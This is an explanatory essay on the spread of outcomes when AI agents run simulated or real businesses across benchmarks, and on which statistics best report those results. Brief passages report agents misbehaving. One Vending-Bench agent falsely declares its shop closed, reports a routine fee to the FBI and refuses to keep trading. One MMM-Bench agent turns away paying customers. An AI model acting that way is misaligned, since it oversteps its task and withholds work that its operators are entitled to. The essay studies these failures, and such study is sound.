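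Evaluators can use these tools only with models they run themselves, which excludes closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. A deterministic server also does not make an agent more dependable. An agent that makes a profit with sampling seed 1 will make the same profit every time someone repeats that run, but it may go bankrupt with seed 2, or with seed 1 if one word of the instructions changes. Determinism is useful for studying the spread in outcomes because it lets an evaluator change only the sampling seed.

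### Suppliers, users and judges played by language models

When a second language model plays the suppliers or customers, its random sampling adds to the variance caused by the agent's own. If this model also decides the prices, the same negotiation can end at a different price in the next run, and a persuasive agent may talk a supplier into selling below cost. Fan and colleagues cite both problems as reasons for using fixed rules to set prices in E-Commerce Bench. Their software also rejects any deal whose price differs from the rule-based quote, so a mistake in the dialogue cannot change what the agent pays.

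The wording can still cost the agent money. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent, and some of these charge inflated prices that an honest supplier might also quote. The agent can recognize them only by what they say, such as an invented deadline or a promise of a discount that never arrives, and a language model writes this text anew in each run. Fan and colleagues accept that this adds noise to their measure of how well agents avoid fraud. It must also add noise to the main score, because money lost to fraud reduces the agent's final assets.

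Some tests also use a language model as the judge. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng et al., 2026), agents carry out tasks that involve images and phone apps, while GPT-5.4 plays the user and Claude 4.5 Sonnet decides whether the agent succeeded. *MM-ToolSandBox* reports a standard deviation below 1.3% both when the judge scored the same recorded runs again, which isolates the judge's contribution, and when complete runs were repeated. However, a benchmark average can be this steady even if the verdicts on individual tasks are not.

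### The same demand, played twice

In MANGO Arena, customers buy about 12 units per period from a Retailer, which orders from a Distributor, which orders from a Factory, which orders from a Supplier. A separate agent runs each company for 12 periods, and an order normally takes three periods to arrive. The world seed fixes customer demand. Amar uses the bullwhip ratio to measure how much each company's orders vary. This ratio is the variance of the company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. A company that simply passes on what its customers order has a ratio of about 1.

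Amar had GPT-6 Luna, a small reasoning model, run all four companies in games where a fire stops the Supplier's production for three periods. The model played each of three seeds twice, and none of its calls failed. The table gives the bullwhip ratio in the first and second game on each seed.

| Company | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 11.0 → 13.6 | 6.3 → 8.5 | 14.2 → 14.3 |
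| Distributor | 10.5 → 65.2 | 5.9 → 36.6 | 14.2 → 13.7 |
| Factory | 88.6 → 132.6 | 6.9 → 113.4 | 83.1 → 52.2 |
| Supplier | 8.0 → 134.2 | 6.6 → 94.2 | 94.2 → 28.0 |

The Supplier's ratio on seed 1 was 17 times as high in the second game as in the first, although customer demand, the fire and the instructions were the same.

Comparing the two games on each seed also roughly separates the world's influence from the agents'. The seed mattered more at the Retailer, which deals with the customers directly, than at the Factory. The Retailer's two ratios on any one seed were at most 2.6 apart, and seed 2 gave the lowest ratio both times. At the Factory, seed 2 gave by far the calmest game in the first round and a very turbulent one in the second. An evaluator who saw only the first round might have concluded that seed 2 was an easy market for factories.

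The reruns also changed the fire's apparent effect. In the second round, the Factory's average ratio was 17.1 without a fire and 99.4 with one, so the fire seemed to make the swings about six times as large. In the first round, the ratio was 63.6 without a fire and 59.5 with one, although some calls had failed in the games without a fire. Broader findings changed less between rounds. In both rounds, the two models that Amar reran, Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made orders swing more at all four companies than a rule that passes on every order unchanged.

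Amar attributes the differences between Luna's games to the model's sampling alone. Sampling is probably the main cause, but the comparison does not isolate it. The model ran on a hosted service, where batching could also have altered its outputs. Between the rounds, Amar also raised the answer limit from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens and sent fewer requests in parallel.

### Failed calls

These changes were meant to fix another source of variation, failed calls. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and eight of Luna's failed. The simulator recorded each failure as both an order for zero units and a broken rule, which raised the bullwhip ratio and the number of violations.

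Luna's failed calls had exceeded a limit of 20 requests per minute, and these failures stopped once the software kept to that limit. DeepSeek's failed calls had reached the limit on answer length. Even with that limit tripled to 12,000 tokens, seven calls failed because the model used all the tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer.

A rate limit is unrelated to how well a model runs a company, but a model that reasons until it runs out of tokens would also fail to place a real company's order. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses a rule that separates such cases. It tests models that write their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. A model gets a replacement attempt only if the experiment's control software, the connection to the provider or a hosted service fails. Syntax errors and misuse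 of the interface count against the model. By the same logic, Luna's failures would justify a rerun and DeepSeek's would stay in the results.

Amar's separate log records every failed call, whatever its cause, but a game with a missing order still differs from one with no orders missing.

Researchers can also mistake ordinary randomness for the effect of failed calls. An earlier draft of the MANGO Arena paper attributed Luna's first-round results to failed calls, but the games in the table varied enormously even without any.

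### Changes by the provider

An evaluator who uses a model through its provider's service knows the model's name but cannot inspect the weights, software or hardware behind it. If the provider changes any of these during an experiment, the later runs are not true repeats of the earlier ones. Even a routine upgrade could have an effect, since the same calculation can give a different result on another GPU or software version, as Thinking Machines Lab points out. A change to the default settings could also affect any evaluation that relies on them.

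The risk grows with the length of the experiment, and Lehmann and Vahdati's took 29 days. The risk is greatest when all of one model's runs finish before another's begin, because a change in between would look like a difference between the models. Evaluators cannot prevent such changes, but they can alternate between models, record the date of every run, and repeat some of the first runs at the end to see whether the results differ.

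### Separating the sources

To find out how much one source contributes, an evaluator has to hold the others still and let that one vary.

| Source | How to hold it still | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Deterministic server and a fixed sampling seed | Change only the sampling seed |
| Rounding and batching | Deterministic server | Repeat runs at temperature 0 on an ordinary server |
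| Simulated people | Fixed rules and scripted replies | Compare the spread with and without the script |
| World events | Fixed world seed | Several runs on each of several seeds |
| Judge | Scoring by rule | Score the same recordings again |

Replaying a recorded list of actions is a useful first check, because in a fixed world the same actions must produce the same score. Lehmann and Vahdati replayed their recorded games and required the scores to agree. They also ran one finished agent ten times on the same 20 games, and its average score had a standard deviation of 3.99 points on a scale with a maximum of 100. Since the games respond consistently to the same actions, this variation must have come from the agent's side. It is larger than the 2.80 points that models gained on average by revising their scaffolds, so comparing one run before a revision with one run after it could easily give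 the wrong answer about whether a single scaffold improved.

When two sources are independent and their effects simply add up, their variances add up too, but their standard deviations do not. Suppose final balances have a standard deviation of $5,000 when a language model plays the suppliers and $4,000 when a script does (the figures are invented). The suppliers' own contribution is then

√(5,000² − 4,000²) = $3,000

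This is only a rough guide. A late delivery hurts only an agent that has let its stock run low, so the effects of the world and the agent don't simply add up. The calculation also needs many runs, because with five per condition, either standard deviation could be wrong by a factor of two.

### Policy or chance?

In research on agents, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. For a language model that samples, the policy is a set of probabilities. In a given situation, for example, the model might order 40 cans with a probability of 73% and 60 cans with a probability of 27%. Fan and colleagues credit differences in outcome to policy and not to chance. By this definition, however, two runs of the same model have the same policy, so a difference in policy cannot explain why one ends with more money than the other.

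The claim is much stronger for averages. All the models in E-Commerce Bench faced the same market, so with enough runs, a difference between two models' average results would come almost entirely from their policies. With five runs per model, chance still strongly affects many of the comparisons.

Agents in Fan and colleagues' simulation choose between faster and slower shipping. For nine of the 18 models, the share of fast shipments differed by more than 30 percentage points between runs of the same model. Fan and colleagues conclude that the choice reflects sampling rather than policy. The same reasoning applies to differences between runs in how much money the agents have at the end of the year.

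When a shop fails in a fixed market, the agent's own choices led to the failure, not the economy. The chance of such a failure is a property of the agent's policy, just as its average profit is. But a single year is not enough to estimate that chance, since the same GPT-5.5 policy produced two bankruptcies and three very profitable years.

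## How does a small early difference become a profit or a ruin?

Two runs of the same agent usually start to differ within their first few hundred tokens, but most of those differences never affect how much money the agent makes. For example, it can order the same 40 cans with a polite email or a blunt one. An early difference can decide how the year ends only if something preserves it or makes it grow.

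A small early difference may compound, since a shop that earns more in January can buy more stock in February. A run may also enter a state it does not leave, such as bankruptcy, or find a good strategy or supplier that another run never finds. All three can happen in the same shop.

### Profit that buys more stock

Suppose a shop reinvests everything it has, and each month multiplies its capital by either 1.25 or 0.9, with equal chance (the figures are invented). A run with *k* good months ends the year with this multiple of its stake:

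1.25ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ

The average monthly factor is 1.075, so the mean after a year is 1.075¹² ≈ 2.38 times the stake. The median run has six good months and six bad ones and ends with about 2.03 times the stake. The best possible run ends with 14.6 times the stake and the worst with 0.28 times, and each has a 1 in 4,096 chance. About 61% of runs finish below the mean, and 7% lose money.

Reinvestment causes much of this spread. The standard deviation is 61% of the mean with reinvestment, but it would be 32% if the shop gained 25% or lost 10% of its original stake each month.

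A good January is worth no more than a good December in this example, because the order of the factors doesn't change their product. But with a stake of $500, a good January leaves the shop $175 ahead of a bad one, and that lead grows to about $388 on average by the end of the year.

Fixed costs can bankrupt a shop that compounding losses alone would only shrink, since multiplying the capital by 0.9 never brings it to zero. The $2 daily fee in Vending-Bench comes to $60 a month, which is 12% of a $500 stake but 60% of a $100 one.

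Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of capital by giving GPT-4o mini different stakes, with five runs for each. Cutting the stake from $500 to $100 sharply reduced the number of units sold, since the agent had less time to place an order before the fee used up its money. Raising it to $2,500 increased sales only slightly, since a machine with 12 slots can't make use of that much extra stock. The runs varied too much to be sure of even this small increase.

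E-Commerce Bench similarly limits what each product category and each store can sell in a day. For one accessory on a promotion Saturday, these limits cut expected sales from 128 units to 9. Fan and colleagues found that growth slowed after the first quarter of the year. Compounding can therefore widen the gap between two runs while both shops are small, but the slower shop may catch up once the leader reaches the limits.

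In Business Arena, models that held more capital in stock and unpaid sales tended to earn more. Pan and colleagues measured the peak value of each shop's stock and unpaid sales as a share of its starting capital. This peak was 199% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22% for Qwen 3.7 Max, and across the 15 models its rank correlation with final net worth is about 0.91. The correlation is limited evidence about why runs of one model differ, because it compares different models. The measure also partly restates success, since a shop can hardly exceed 100% without having made profits or taken out loans.

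*SidConArena* (2026) describes the same process in a trading game. An agent made decisions that each looked reasonable at the time, but it bought few productive assets early on and had little to convert into points at the end. This is a single illustrative game, with no repeat in which the same agent invested early.

The size of the gaps between runs in E-Commerce Bench is at least compatible with compounding. For the median model among the 14 that never went bankrupt, the best run finished with 2.76 times as much money as the worst. In the invented example, the best of five runs typically finishes with about 3.7 times as much as the worst, so ordinary monthly luck could produce the median gap. Qwen3.7-Max's best run finished with 57 times as much as its worst, and the example's monthly luck could not produce that gap because it exceeds the ratio between the best and worst possible years.

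### States that a run does not leave

Suppose a run has a 0.1% chance each day of stopping for good. The chance that it is still trading after a year is 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69, so about 31% of year-long runs stop. Only about 3% of 30-day runs with the same agent stop. An evaluator who ran it ten times for a month would probably see no failures.

A run's hazard rate is its risk of stopping at each moment, given that it has lasted that long. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents have a constant hazard rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. Ord reasoned that a longer task has more steps, each of which could end the attempt. The success rate would then halve each time the task lengthened by a fixed amount, called the half-life. At a constant daily hazard of 0.1%, a fifth of all runs would have stopped after 223 days and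 half after 693.

Ord has since withdrawn the idea. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), later analyses found that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. They fitted a Weibull curve, in which the share of runs still going at time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*s*)^κ]

Here *s* sets the timescale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ = 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. In one analysis, κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models.

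The difference matters to anyone who extrapolates from a short test. If κ = 0.7 and 31% of runs still stop within a year, about 6% stop in the first 30 days, twice as many as with a constant hazard. An evaluator who saw that 6% and assumed a constant hazard would predict that 54% of runs stop within a year, instead of 31%.

However, a falling rate does not prove that individual runs become safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a mixture of tasks with different risks produces the same pattern, and so does a mixture of runs. Suppose half the runs have a daily hazard of 1% and the other half 0.01%. The riskier runs tend to fail first, so the average hazard among the survivors falls from about 0.5% to 0.04% over a year, even though no run's risk has changed. Real agents differ this much. Five of the 11 models that Han and colleagues tested in EnterpriseArena never survived,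 while the best one usually did.

### How GPT-5.5 went bankrupt by day 17

In E-Commerce Bench, early choices can make a run fragile because the agent pays for stock at once but waits weeks for the money to return. The goods have to arrive, sell and ship. The revenue is then held in escrow for nine days, after which the agent has to withdraw it. In one example from Fan and colleagues, an order of 40 units costs ¥2,447 on the first day and brings in its first cash on day 16.

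By 3 January, one of the two GPT-5.5 runs that went bankrupt had too little in the bank to cover its daily costs of ¥460. Both runs ended on day 17, each about ¥10,500 in debt, after ten overdrawn days in a row.

The bankruptcies came too early to fit a constant daily risk well. If the risk were the same every day and high enough to bankrupt two runs in five within a year, the chance that two bankruptcies would both come by day 17 would be about 0.3%. This is only two runs, and the calculation was done after the result was known, but the wider pattern also points to the start of the year. In 49 of the 90 runs, the bank balance reached its lowest point in January.

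Of the 17 runs that had a negative balance on at least one morning, seven survived. One Claude Opus 4.6 run survived 15 such mornings because they were scattered through the year. On 66 of the 177 mornings with a negative balance across all runs, the shop's sales account held enough to cover the shortfall, and the agent only had to withdraw the money.

The rules of a simulation affect whether an agent can recover from a mistake. In Business Arena, one GPT-5.5 run had no cash on day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock. The agent sold off the slow-moving goods, stopped advertising, reset its prices and made buyers pay for export freight and tariffs. Business Arena lets an agent sell stock immediately at 85% of its cost, so $90,000 of stock is worth up to $76,500. E-Commerce Bench pays only 10% for stock left over when an agent closes a store. The same overbuying could therefore bankrupt an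 agent in E-Commerce Bench but only set it back in Business Arena.

### Two Claude runs and a Gemini run that recovered

A run can also stop while it still has money. The clearest examples come from the original Vending-Bench, with models from early 2025.

In the best of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs, the agent tracked how many units of each product remained, how fast they sold and which sold best, and it identified a rise in sales at weekends. Late in the run, when money was tight, it cut an order to 60 cans of Red Bull after noting that 46 were left and that six or seven sold each day. Even in this run, the agent often ordered new stock when it could have refilled the machine from its own storeroom.

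The shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent had an email with the expected date of a delivery, and on the morning of that date it acted as though the goods had arrived, although they could still come later that day. Its instruction to restock the machine failed, and it treated the error as a breakdown of the whole system. It also misread the rules, which set the condition for failure as ten days of unpaid fees, not ten days without sales.

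At message 245 of 1,076, the agent announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a crime. The simulation kept prompting it to continue, but it repeatedly replied that no business existed. It still had nearly all its money but never traded again.

Backlund and Petersson note that a person could have recovered by waiting for the delivery email or checking the storeroom later. The agent probably failed to recover because each new step began from a history full of its own statements that the business was dead. A full memory doesn't explain the failure, since across nine models the average day on which sales stopped was almost unrelated to the average day on which the memory filled up (a correlation of 0.167).

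Still, comparing the two Sonnet runs gives only anecdotal evidence about causes, since they differed in thousands of ways besides the mistaken delivery.

One Gemini 2.0 Flash run began in much the same way. At message 245, the agent wrote that its business had failed and it could not continue. It did nothing useful for more than 700 messages. Then it started writing its replies as a story about itself, and in the story the character checked its inbox. The agent noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It tried restocking again, and the machine made some sales.

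Such states are therefore not always permanent, and even a small chance of recovery can greatly reduce the number of stopped runs. If each stopped run in the earlier example had a 0.5% daily chance of trading again, about 15% of runs would be stopped at the end of the year instead of 31%. The recovered runs would still have lost time, which a count of open shops doesn't show.

### Finding the good idea

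The best measured example of discovery comes from *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced AGENT4SCI. In AGENT4SCI, an agent receives a published machine-learning model for a scientific problem and has 12 hours to improve it. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each of six benchmarks four times, and the table shows its improvement over the published model on three of them.

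| Benchmark | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFDelta | 64.4% | 65.3% | 32.5% | 29.4% | 19.6 |
| Mars-Bench | 46.4% | 45.1% | 47.6% | 44.3% | 1.5 |
| CheMixHub | 11.9% | 12.4% | 10.7% | 11.3% | 0.7 |

In PFDelta, the model predicts how power flows through an electricity network, and the score measures how far its predictions break the physical balance of power. The main insight was to change what the model learns to minimize. In the first run, the agent did this by adding a version of the score to the training objective. The two runs out of four that found such a change improved the model about twice as much as the other two.

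The mean improvement was 47.9%, but no run came within 15 points of it. The difference between the two pairs of runs accounts for more than 99% of the variance. The gain on Mars-Bench was also large but more consistent, because it came mainly from replacing part of the model with a stronger one, a standard step that the agent took in every run. Results varied widely when success depended on an idea that the agent did not reliably have.

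Four runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the idea appears, since two successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. PFDelta is also the only one of the six benchmarks with this pattern.

In the business simulations, there is good reason to expect results to depend on what an agent discovers, but less evidence that they do. Agents search only a small part of the market. In E-Commerce Bench, the model that searched most widely contacted only 14.3% of the 424 honest suppliers in a year, and the one that searched least contacted 2.4%. In Business Arena, the two leading models bought only seven or eight different products on average, while the best scripted strategy bought 52 and earned more than twice as much as either. When an agent tries so few products and suppliers, its results could depend heavily on which ones it happens to try first.

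Chance finds can be costly too. Qwen3.7-Max spent an average of ¥67,400 per run with fraudulent suppliers, but the averages and standard deviations from Fan and colleagues show that all of it came from one of the five runs. In that run, the agent placed 44 orders with a single fraudulent supplier and paid it about ¥337,000. The shop must have been selling well to spend more than three times its starting stake this way, so the fraud probably reduced the shop's profit without ruining it.

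An early discovery must also last to separate two runs for a whole year, and agents often fail to hold on to a good price. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. They measured how much each agent overpaid relative to the best price it had already won, and compared this with how much it would have overpaid if the same prices had come in random order. For 16 of the 18 models, the overpayment was larger in the actual order. An agent that wins a low price in January may therefore have little advantage from it by June.

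### Restarting from a saved day

Restarting a run from a saved point can test these explanations in a way that finished runs cannot. Pan and colleagues built software that saves the whole state of a Business Arena run, including the market, the agent's files and the exact text the agent will read next, so that several continuations can start from the same point.

They used this for a search with Qwen 3.8 Max. Each of two saved runs continued in three branches, and after a fixed interval the two most promising of the six branches became the new starting points. One search made this selection every five simulated days and another made it every day. A third condition ran six complete games. Each condition used 180 simulated days in total.

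| Method | Best final net worth |
|---|---|
| Select every five days | $108,878 |
| Select every day | $93,111 |
| Six complete runs | $93,268 |

The branch that was ahead after one day did not lead to the best final result. Pan and colleagues take this as direct evidence of delayed consequences. A shop that has just bought good stock has paid for it but not yet sold it, so choosing between branches every day can discard the one that made the better investment. After five days, some of the goods have arrived and sold, so the choice is better informed.

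This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. It is a case study of one model in one world, with a single search for each interval, and the values before the last day are estimates. Early leads would often disappear even without delays. In the compounding example, a run with a bad January finishes ahead of a run with a good January 26% of the time and ties with it 15% of the time.

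The difference of about $15,700 between the two searches is also small compared with Qwen 3.8 Max's standard deviation of about $51,000 in the main Business Arena results. Since the model made a profit on average in those results but lost money in seven of its ten runs, at least one run must have ended above $111,000. That ordinary run did better than the five-day search, although it used different agent software.

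The same software could answer the more basic question of how early a result is decided. An evaluator could save ten runs on day 5, continue each of them ten times, and split the variance of the final results into two parts:

total variance = variance between the saved states' averages + average variance among continuations of one state

If the first part is large, the first five days largely determined the outcome, whereas if the second is large, most of the effect of chance came later. Repeating this for days 10, 15 and 20 would show when the runs diverge towards different outcomes.

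### What the shape of the results can reveal

Compounding alone produces one broad group of results with a long tail of very profitable runs, so the mean is higher than the median. A state that runs cannot leave produces a cluster of results at a low value, which is zero in EnterpriseArena and slightly below the starting balance in the original Vending-Bench. Discovery can produce separate clusters well above that low value, as in PFDelta.

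Some of GPT-5.5's runs in E-Commerce Bench failed, but three survived. The standard deviation of those three, calculated from the published figures, was roughly ¥320,000, or 27% of their mean. This is close to the 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came first. Apart from the risk of failure in its first weeks, GPT-5.5 looks about as steady as Sol.

The shape of the outcome distribution alone cannot identify a mechanism, especially with five runs. A supplier that lets one shop grow faster than the others would produce the same long tail as a series of lucky months. For GPT-5.5, the bank balance records identify the mechanism, because they show that the shop ran out of cash before any revenue arrived. No comparable record explains the gap between Qwen3.7-Max's best and worst years.

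## Should results be reported as means, medians or worst cases?

GPT-5.5's mean of ¥702,000 in E-Commerce Bench averages two bankruptcies and three good years. Its median is the poorest of the three good years, and its worst result is a bankruptcy. A reader who saw only the median would not know that the agent ever went bankrupt.

### Fifteen real businesses

A test with only 15 results shows how much the choice of statistic matters. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), models think up their own businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. All 15 lost money.

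| Model | Profit of each business, from best to worst | Total sales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | 1 |

Astra's best business made more profit than Claude's best or Gemini's best, and the same holds at every rank down to the worst. Any summary that rewards higher profits will therefore put Astra first, whether it is the mean, the median or the worst case.

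The choice of measure affects whether Claude or Gemini ranks higher. Claude has the better mean (−$203 against −$256) and median (−$134 against −$273), but its worst business lost $503, while Gemini's worst lost $311.

That $503 loss came from Same Day Funeral Programs, which had more revenue than any of Claude's other businesses. Its two sales totaled $338, so it must have spent about $840. The Claude business with the smallest loss made no sales.

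The 15 businesses are not exact repeats of one run, because they sold different things. Choosing an idea was part of the task, so some of the variation comes from the agent. But nobody can reset the real market and run the funeral business again from the same start. All 15 also traded during the same few days of the Christmas season, and another week might have suited other ideas.

Astra came first without a single sale. Faisal reports that it spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and turned away customers who wanted to pay. Andon Labs says it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". A Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), adds that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

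A business that did nothing at all would have finished at $0, ahead of all 15. Reporting the median or minimum instead of the mean can't correct for that, so a report also needs to state what an inactive agent would have scored. In Business Arena, where overheads continue whether or not the shop trades, an inactive agent that starts with $80,000 would finish with about $74,000.

An estimate of what a good operator could achieve also helps readers interpret results. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year in Vending-Bench 2, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

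### The mean and the median

The mean is the right summary for someone who will bear the combined result of many runs. A hundred businesses like Claude's would lose about $20,300 in total, which is 100 times the mean loss. Multiplying the median loss by 100 gives only $13,400, which is too low because the median doesn't reflect how much the funeral business lost. If that business had lost its whole $1,000, the median would still be −$134, but the mean would have fallen to −$302.

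The mean is a poor guide to how a single run will probably turn out. One of Claude's five businesses accounts for half of its total loss, and the other four lost $128 on average. The median describes the typical run better, since half the runs did at least that well and half did no better.

The mean and median can fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged $89,423 in Business Arena, above its $80,000 stake, although seven of its ten runs lost money. The median of ten runs is halfway between the fifth and sixth results, which were both losses for Qwen. Pan and colleagues do not list the individual results in their table, but a median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so Qwen's must have been between about $38,000 and $80,000.

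The choice between mean and median also reverses the order of Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher mean, but six of its runs lost money, which put its median below the stake. Opus 4.6 had only four losing runs, so its median was at or above the stake. A buyer who planned to run one shop for one month would have reason to prefer Opus 4.6.

### The geometric mean

The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard lets readers switch from the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean to the geometric mean. To calculate it, multiply the *n* results together and take the *n*th root:

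geometric mean = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *xₙ*)^(1/*n*)

The geometric mean suits quantities that multiply over time. For the invented shop in the previous section, the geometric mean of the two monthly factors is √(1.25 × 0.9) ≈ 1.061. Compounding this factor over twelve months gives the median run's result, while compounding the arithmetic mean gives the higher figure that most runs fell short of.

The same reasoning applies to whole runs if an owner reinvests everything from one year in the next. But every run in Vending-Bench 2 starts with $500, so the results of separate runs add up instead of multiplying, and the geometric mean mainly penalizes uneven results.

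The penalty becomes extreme near zero. For the five invented balances in the first section ($0, $400, $1,800, $2,300 and $8,000), the geometric mean is zero, however well the other four runs did. If the bankrupt run had ended with $1, the geometric mean would be about $420, and with $100, it would be about $1,060. The same $99 difference raises the arithmetic mean by only about $20.

A leaderboard that reports the geometric mean therefore needs a published rule for empty accounts, such as counting every balance below $1 as $1. The geometric mean also isn't meaningful for negative numbers, so MMM-Bench's losses must first be converted to final balances. The resulting geometric means are about $779 for Claude and $741 for Gemini. Claude still leads, but by $38 instead of the $54 between their arithmetic means.

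### The worst run

The minimum is easy to understand and is a result that actually occurred. But it tends to fall as evaluators add runs, because a new run can lower it and cannot raise it.

The expected worst result falls as the number of runs grows, even when the agent stays the same. If we pick at random from Claude's five businesses, a single business averages −$203, the worse of two averages −$292, the worst of three −$368 and the worst of four −$438. The worst of all five is −$503. For results that follow a bell curve, the expected minimum is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean with five runs, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred.

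This made one comparison in the original Vending-Bench unfair. Backlund and Petersson had one person with no prior knowledge of the task do it for five hours. The person finished with $844.05, which put them third on mean net worth, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. They beat all nine models in the column of worst results, but they had only one run, so it counted as their worst.

If the person and a model were equally skilled and equally erratic, the person's one run would beat the lowest of the model's five runs five times out of six, because each of the six runs would be equally likely to be the lowest. Backlund and Petersson acknowledge this imbalance but still expect people to vary much less than the models, partly because the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely no matter how many times they played. They may well be right, but one person's opinion of their own reliability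 is weak evidence.

Evaluators often run some agents more times than others. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs ran the newer models six times and the earlier ones five. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which uses 107 planning and scheduling tasks, averaged three runs for one of its 14 agents and ran the others once. The means remain comparable, although some are more precise than others. Comparing minimums would put the agents with more runs at a disadvantage, unless the evaluator first drew the same number of runs from each.

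### Quantiles and expected shortfall

A quantile is the value below which a given share of results falls. The median is the 50% quantile, and the 10% quantile separates the worst tenth of runs from the rest. Unlike the minimum, the 10% quantile settles towards a fixed value as evaluators add runs.

With five runs, a 10% quantile depends largely on how it is calculated. One common rule interpolates between the two worst results and gives −$373 for Claude, although no business lost that amount. Another takes the nearest actual result and gives −$503.

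A quantile also doesn't show how bad the results beyond it are. Two agents could have the same results in 96 of 100 runs, but in the four worst runs one could lose $100 each time and the other $10,000. Their 5% quantiles would still be the same.

Expected shortfall was designed to include that information. It is the average result among the worst given share of runs. If *Q*(*u*) is the quantile for share *u*, the expected shortfall for the worst share α is

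ES(α) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α *Q*(*u*) d*u*

Expected shortfall is the average of a chosen share of the runs, counted from the worst. With five runs, the worst 40% is two runs, which average −$340 for Claude and −$307 for Gemini. The worst three runs, or 60%, average −$271 for Claude and −$296 for Gemini, so the order reverses. The two models are level when the share is about half. Anyone who reports expected shortfall should therefore choose the share before seeing the results.

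The measure needs many runs. With only five, the worst 10% is half a run, so the estimate is just the minimum. Claude's poor result in the bad tail also depends on one business, Same Day Funeral Programs. Without it, Claude's worst loss would have been $177, and only one of Gemini's five businesses did better than that. A later section covers how much can be learned about rarer losses from a few runs.

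### Counting successes and failures

The share of runs that lose money is the simplest measure of risk. It was 100% for all three models in MMM-Bench, so it could not distinguish them, but in Business Arena it ranged from zero to 100%. This measure counts a loss of $1 the same as a loss of the whole stake, and it depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses.

Someone who needs an agent to succeed every time may care more about pass^k, the probability that all of *k* attempts succeed. Its optimistic counterpart is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent made *m* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, the estimates are

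pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. A benchmark with many tasks averages these figures over the tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated best-case and worst-case results over five attempts for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview, in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. Devstral-2, in a simpler scaffold, solved 63.5% on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once in five and 49.1% in all five.

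These figures also show that the randomness is concentrated in some of the tasks. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve only 0.5% of them in all five attempts and 88% in at least one. The real figures are much closer together, so the agent must solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. In a typical set of five attempts, its results were mixed on about 37% of tasks, compared with 27% for Devstral-2.

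The same formulas work for a business simulation once the evaluator defines success. In the table, a Business Arena run succeeds if it finishes with at least the stake, and the formulas use *k* = 3.

| Model | Runs that kept the stake | At least one success in three (pass@3) | Three successes in three (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 of 10 | 100% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 8 of 10 | 100% | 47% |
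| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 10 | 97% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 10 | 83% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3 of 10 | 71% | 1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest mean in Business Arena, but by this estimate, if it ran three shops, at least one would lose money about 30% of the time. If Qwen 3.8 Max ran three shops, one would probably make a profit, but all three almost never would.

A business benchmark usually has a single task, so these estimates are rougher than the coding estimates, which average over 500 tasks. With *k* = 5 and five runs, pass^k for one task can only be zero or 100%. Like any count of successes, it also leaves out how much money the agent made or lost.

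### The best of several runs

Best of *k* is the highest score among *k* runs. It rises with *k* for the same reason that the minimum falls, so a fair comparison uses the same *k* for every agent.

Reporting the best result makes sense when failed attempts do little harm and someone can recognize a success. Both conditions hold in AGENT4SCI, where agents try to improve published scientific models. A research team can run an agent four times, keep the most accurate model and delete the rest. Zhong and colleagues report the best agent's gain on each of 20 benchmarks, which ranges from 1.1% to 64.4%. They also publish averages for the four agents, but they decline to treat these as a ranking because long runs vary so much.

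The 64.4% was Claude Opus 4.6's gain on PFDelta, the power-grid benchmark. It matches the first of the four repeats in the previous section, but two of the other repeats gained only about 30%. If one of those had been the main run, Claude's published gain would have been about half as large. Across all possible pairs of the four repeats, the better run gains 59.5% on average, compared with 47.9% for a single run. Reporting both averages would let a research team estimate how much a second attempt helps, which it can't do from a single best result.

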